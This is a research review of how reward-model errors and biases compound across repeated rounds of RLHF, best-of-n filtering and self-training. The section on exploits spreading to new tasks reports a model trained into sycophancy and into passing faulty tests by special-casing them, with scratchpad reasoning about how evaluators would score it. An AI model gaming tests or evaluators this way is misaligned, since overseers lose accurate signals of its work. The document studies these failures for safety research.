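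Ren and colleagues prove that when each learner trains on its predecessor's examples, belief concentrates after enough generations on a single rule that is a peak of the prior. The examples initially compete with the prior, but they come from a learner with the same prior, so the prior's influence accumulates. Filtering between generations excludes some rules, so the process settles on a peak among those that remain. Ren and colleagues name ReST among the methods that fit this description.

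A reward model acts as the filter. If it rejects responses with a harmful habit, it can stop the learner's bias from growing. If it shares the learner's bias, the two effects compound. Suppose a reward bonus multiplies a feature's odds by 1.65 per round, which would take the feature from 10% to 94% of responses in ten rounds. If the learner's own tendency multiplies the odds by another 1.2, they roughly double each round, and the feature reaches 99% in the same time.

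An experiment with language models that invented acronyms illustrates the effect. The models learned from examples in the prompt instead of training, and they tend to prefer common words. In one setting, 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, and without a filter that share grew to about 94%. When a filter let through only uncommon words, the final share was between 22% and 50% across five starting mixtures. In a related test, responses grew longer over repeated rounds of DPO, and asking the judge to prefer concise answers limited the growth.

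Amplification depends on how each learner chooses its rule. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a theorem by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, which shows that a chain of learners converges to the prior if each learner samples its rule from the posterior. A rule with a prior probability of 60% would then appear about 60% of the time, whereas learners who always pick the most probable rule would end up using it every time. Sampling at a low temperature favours a language model's most likely outputs, so it moves training toward using one rule every time.

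### Exact theory and real training

The formula π₀ exp(t r/β) assumes that each policy fits its reweighted data exactly. Wei and Zhang list a similar assumption as a limitation of their analysis, since real training may stop early or find an imperfect solution. Incomplete training slows the compounding of reward errors, but consistent fitting errors compound in the same way, because each round starts from the distorted policy left by the previous one.

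With a finite number of samples, rare responses can drop out by chance. A response with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among 10,000 samples. If the policy reproduced only what it was trained on, a missing response could never return. This would remove many rare exploits, along with rare excellent answers, but a network that generalizes can produce both again.

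Training on small samples can also change how often a feature appears when it has no effect on reward, even if neither the reward model nor the learner is biased. Suppose half of all responses have such a feature, and each round trains the policy on 100 responses, with sampling as the only source of error. The share of responses with the feature typically moves by about 5 percentage points in the first round and is about 21 points from its starting value after twenty rounds.

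The basic result also assumes a fixed reward model. Fresh human judgments could correct its errors between rounds, but people's preferences may shift toward the policy's outputs. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by moving users' preferences slightly toward the average features of the latest outputs after every round. Without reference data, any output with distinctive features can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the policy and users' preferences. Different starting points can therefore lead to different final outputs, and users come to prefer whichever output training reaches.

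In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a slowly changing preference that initially favoured airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the preference initially favoured cats, the images shifted towards cats instead. When real images made up 90% of each training set, the class proportions stayed close to uniform in both cases. Wei and colleagues' proven guarantee for mixed data requires a sufficiently large share of reference data, and this requirement is stricter when preferences drift than when the reward is fixed.

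## How have repeated rounds behaved in trained models, and what has limited the drift?

In theory, a reward model's errors compound when training alternates between resampling and reweighting. Real training uses only a few rounds and never fits the reweighted data exactly, so the effect could be much weaker. Few experiments have trained with a reward-weighted loss for several rounds and measured quality independently, and much of the evidence comes from DPO and PPO.

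### ReST's second round

The most direct evidence comes from Gulcehre and colleagues, who ran a second round of ReST on the German–English benchmark, using new translations from the first round's policy and three filtering steps. The average proxy reward rose 5.3 points, from 77.8 to 83.1. On an internal English–Chinese dataset, the second round added 0.8 points.

Human raters read a source sentence and two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a version of ReST, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model, but the versions ranked differently by human score than by proxy reward. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that a single round of sampling is best by human scores, even though proxy reward keeps growing with more rounds. If quality fell in the second round, as this implies, ReST had begun to overoptimize by then. The second round added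 both new samples and more filtering, so the experiment can't show which caused any decline.

The reward model was least reliable on bad translations. Its scores varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower than among better ones. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect it had learned mostly from good translations. If some bad translations get high scores, a filter will keep them, and the next round will start from a policy that has learned to imitate them.

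ReST keeps the original human translations in every dataset to stop the policy from diverging. But with 100 samples per source sentence, they make up only about 1% of the data before filtering. The guarantees for mixing in reference data require it to be more than half of the mix, even in the mildest case.

One version of ReST replaced the plain likelihood loss with a method that adds a learned value function and a KL penalty for departing from the supervised policy. Gulcehre and colleagues credit these additions for its high human ratings, although the plain loss reached higher proxy rewards. The explicit penalty may therefore have limited exploitation better than the retained translations did, but its effect can't be separated from that of the value function because both were added together.

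### Exploits that spread to new tasks

In a 2024 experiment, researchers rewarded GPT-3.5 Turbo for bad behaviour to see whether it would spread to other tasks. They built four training tasks that gave high scores for exploits such as sycophancy, and four test tasks with different exploits. In one test task, the model had to choose between a good program that failed a faulty test and a useless one that passed all the tests by special-casing them.

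Training ran for 15 rounds. In each round, the model gave five answers to every prompt, an evaluator picked the highest-scoring one, and the model trained on 400 of the selected answers, 100 from each training task. The model could reason in a scratchpad that the evaluator ignored. By the end, it exploited the test tasks 2.6 times as often on average as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on one task to 19 points on the choice between programs. In its scratchpad, the model also reasoned more often about how an evaluator would judge its answer and about what the user believed.

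This selection was strong. Suppose the model initially exploits a training prompt 10% of the time, and any exploit scores higher than an honest answer. The best of five answers is then an exploit 41% of the time. If training fits the selected answers exactly, that share rises to 93% after a second round and almost 100% after a third, so fifteen rounds are far more than enough to teach the exploit on the training tasks. The test tasks never contributed to the score, so the increase there came from generalization, not from a search for exploits on those tasks.

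This experiment doesn't show how fast a small reward error would grow. The exploit scored higher on every training prompt, whereas with a typical reward model exploits score higher only on some. Exploitation may also have spread without repeated rounds. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo high-scoring answers written by GPT-4, as fine-tuning data or as examples in the prompt, exploitation of unfamiliar tasks rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2. They didn't run PPO on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether online RL would have spread the exploits further.

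### Retraining without selection

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less amplification when models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. They fine-tuned a seed model on a few examples of a trait, such as sycophancy, hopelessness or superstitious optimism. The seed model answered questions, its answers became the next model's training data, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100. A run counted as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later.

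Under supervised fine-tuning, most traits persisted or faded. Larger datasets kept a trait steady, in some runs for 20 cycles, but didn't strengthen it. Some runs did amplify a trait, but the effect was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in one setting with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated runs that had amplified a trait, using the same seed model but new random seeds, 43 of 170 amplified it again. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did.

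These results fit the theory of reweighting. The supervised experiments weighted every response equally, so any change in the trait had to come from sampling noise, imperfect training or the learner's own tendencies. The 2024 experiment kept only the best of five answers in each round, so the two findings don't conflict.

Roe and colleagues also tested DPO. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, which imitates users who always like the newest version better. This preference rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model, including the trait. They ran both methods with and without restarting from the initial model in each cycle:

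| Method | Start of each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Initial model | Trait persisted or faded |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Previous model | Similar |
| DPO | Initial model | Trait persisted or faded |
| DPO | Previous model | Trait often grew |

The second row is based on fewer tests, but it shows that restarts alone can't explain why supervised fine-tuning rarely amplified traits. Amplification was common only when a consistent preference for the trait was combined with continued training of the same model.

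Restarts may work less reliably than this table suggests. If DPO fitted its data exactly, each cycle would produce

π_new ∝ π_start × (π_latest/π₀)^(1/β),

where π₀ is the initial model and π_start is the model from which the cycle begins. Take β = 0.4, the largest value that Roe and colleagues tried, and suppose the latest model differs from the initial one only in having twice the odds of showing the trait. The new model would have 11.3 times the initial odds if training continued from the latest model, and still 5.7 times if it restarted. The trait would grow either way. In the experiments, each cycle usually trained on 40 to 160 pairs in a single pass, which probably left the model far from an exact fit. Restarts then limited drift by discarding the training from earlier cycles.

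In reward-weighted training, an exact fit to the weighted data doesn't depend on where training starts, so restarting from the original model won't stop reward errors from compounding if the data still come from the latest policy. Restarts help to the extent that training falls short of an exact fit.

Amplification usually damaged the text visibly. In one supervised run, the model's answers turned into strings of lucky emojis. Under continued DPO, sentences became much shorter, but the automated judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs. Developers who monitored only general quality could therefore miss the change.

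### New labels for the reward model

New human judgments can correct a reward model's errors before the next round of training exploits them. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used this approach for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators compared responses in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons using the latest model to keep the reward model accurate on its responses. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in all.

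For the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta used only repeated best-of-n filtering, sampling from the latest model and scoring with the best available reward model. The third version trained only on samples from the second and became worse at some skills, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The lost skills may reflect forgetting rather than exploitation, but training on old samples can also keep a policy closer to its earlier behaviour. From the fifth version, Meta ran PPO after filtering.

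*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested fresh labels in a controlled setting. The experiment used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the pairs, and a new proxy learned from them. PPO then trained the policy against that proxy.

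In the first round, the gold score collapsed, turning negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the supervised policy. When each round of PPO restarted from the supervised policy, the gold score stayed positive at the same distances by the fourth round. This held whether the reward model trained on only the newest comparisons, an equally large sample from all rounds, or all the comparisons together. The first two methods used no more comparisons than the first round, so the benefit didn't come only from more data. Pooling all the comparisons gave the reward model four times as much data and worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

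Gains from retraining flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the proxies were small. With the larger proxies, averaging their scores or using the lowest score came close to the results from pooling the data.

By contrast, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 to handle images, it kept only recent batches of comparisons and dropped those too far from the current policy. That stage used DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. A reward model can still learn from old comparisons how to judge responses the policy no longer produces, which may be why pooling helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

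### Restarting the policy

A policy that has already overoptimized may not recover when given a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from the previous round's policy, while training the reward model on an equal-sized sample of comparisons from all rounds. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the supervised model, with comparisons chosen the same way, improved every round.

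Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. A policy that has settled on a narrow set of responses produces few alternatives for the new reward model to reinforce. They also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Performance improved steadily but stayed below that of a full restart with the smaller reward model, and the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

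These restarts reset more than those in the study by Roe and colleagues. PPO trains on samples from the current policy, so a restarted policy begins again with responses from the supervised model. To get the same effect in reward-weighted training, developers would have to restart both the parameters and the sampling, which would keep the improved reward model but lose the better responses found in earlier rounds.

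### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model between stages of PPO using only the original comparisons. They give more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to produce, multiplying each pair's loss by the same product of probability ratios that Nguyen and colleagues used to correct DPO. This focuses training on the responses where accuracy now matters most. However, the weighting can't add information about responses unlike any in the comparisons, and the bound on the reward model's error gets looser as the largest weight grows.

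On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Retraining the reward model once raised this to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%. These figures are averages over three random seeds. On a chatbot task, a policy of the same size went from 21.3% to 25.3% after the first retraining and to 24.5% after the second.

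The method also changes PPO in other ways. At each stage, it resets the critic and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the supervised one. A separate set of single runs on the summarization task tested these changes:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
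| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Ackermann and colleagues still got about two thirds of the gain, 7.9 of 12.1 points, when they changed only the KL reference, which lets the policy drift further. In this case, keeping the policy close to the supervised one was probably too restrictive, and loosening that constraint did more good than harm.

The remaining gain is hard to attribute to the weights. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. The reward model therefore trained on almost equally weighted data. Larger powers, up to 0.03, also beat PPO but showed no clear trend. The two PPO variants in the table kept the original reward model throughout, so comparing against them can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of training a new reward model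 on the same data. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would separate the two.

### When a bias comes with better answers

New labels work less well when an unwanted feature appears mainly in good responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to create this problem. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of the training pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%.

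The reward model learned to favour responses that mentioned AI, scoring them higher in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. PPO and DPO raised the share of responses with this keyword from 19% to almost 100%.

Selection can amplify such a bias without any search for new responses. In a version where the bias didn't depend on a trigger phrase, the keyword appeared in 45% of single responses, 82% of best-of-4 responses and 97% of best-of-16 responses. The values of n in best-of-n multiply across rounds, so two exact rounds of best-of-4 training would also reach about 97%.

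Using a less biased reward model didn't stop the amplification. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred responses without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-n still selected more responses with the keyword as n grew, because those responses were better in other ways. The bias can therefore spread even if the reward model judges quality correctly. The amplification disappeared when the researchers made responses with and without the keyword about equally good.

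They then tried five rounds of fresh labels. After each round, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and a new reward model trained on all the comparisons. PPO restarted from the initial policy each time. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely under control in the fifth, but response quality also improved more slowly in that round.

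The delay occurred because a feature that both responses in a pair share cancels out of the reward model's loss. By the end of the early rounds, the policy used the keyword in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it in both responses and contained no evidence for or against it. These pairs could only dilute the earlier pairs that favoured the keyword. To teach the reward model that the keyword has no value, annotators would have to compare good answers with and without it.

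Three reward models designed to resist exploitation showed a similar trade-off under PPO. With two of them, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of responses, but the trained policies beat the initial one only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, the policy won more than 90% of the time, but every response contained the keyword.

Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one this strong. They also used the biased comparisons to train reward models for two ordinary policies without this link. PPO then raised the keyword's share from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The reward model's bias still had an effect, but a far smaller one than when the starting policy shared it.

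### Conservative offline training before online RL

Developers can also run an offline stage first and then continue with online RL, as Meta did in the later versions of Llama 2. Sahoo and colleagues, who dispute that staying close to familiar behaviour reduces exploitation, reported that a more cautious offline stage led to more exploitation of the reward models online. Their full results, for a 14-billion-parameter policy, were:

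| DPO penalty (β) | Cumulative exploitation |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues report p < 0.05 for this ordering, but an ordering of only three settings can't reach that level. They also fit a curve with three free parameters to the three points, which they acknowledge guaranteed a perfect fit. They use this curve to recommend a maximum penalty of about 1.08, but the data can't support such a precise limit.

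The reported entropies don't support the proposed explanation, which is that a strong penalty reduces the policy's entropy and leaves a narrow range of responses that online training can exploit quickly. The three policies had almost identical entropies after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82. During online training, the policy with the strongest penalty gained a little entropy, while the one with the weakest penalty lost some. The mathematical argument doesn't support it either, because the paper states that entropy falls or stays the same as the penalty grows, but its proof concludes that entropy rises or stays the same.

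A more serious problem is that Sahoo and colleagues misread the sign of the difference they use to measure exploitation. They divide the proxy reward and the accuracy on mathematics problems by their absolute starting values, subtract the normalized accuracy from the normalized proxy reward, and add up the difference only while it is positive. The difference was mostly negative. They interpret this as the proxy overestimating true performance, but it means that accuracy was higher than the proxy relative to where each started.

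With the weakest penalty, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. That would leave only a constant of about 10⁻⁷ in the denominator, so a later accuracy of 36% would count as roughly 3 million. Almost any correct answer would then make the difference hugely negative, and the measure would record no exploitation at that step. The low total of 31.1 may therefore be a poor indication of how much this policy exploited the reward models.

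Sahoo and colleagues also made the online penalty proportional to the DPO penalty, so the policies trained under different conditions in the online stage. The reward models were trained on general chat comparisons, while the true reward was accuracy on mathematics problems. Some of the gap could reflect this difference in tasks rather than an effect of the offline stage. A fair test would use the same online penalty for every policy, repeat each run with several random seeds, and measure changes in proxy and true reward on a common scale.
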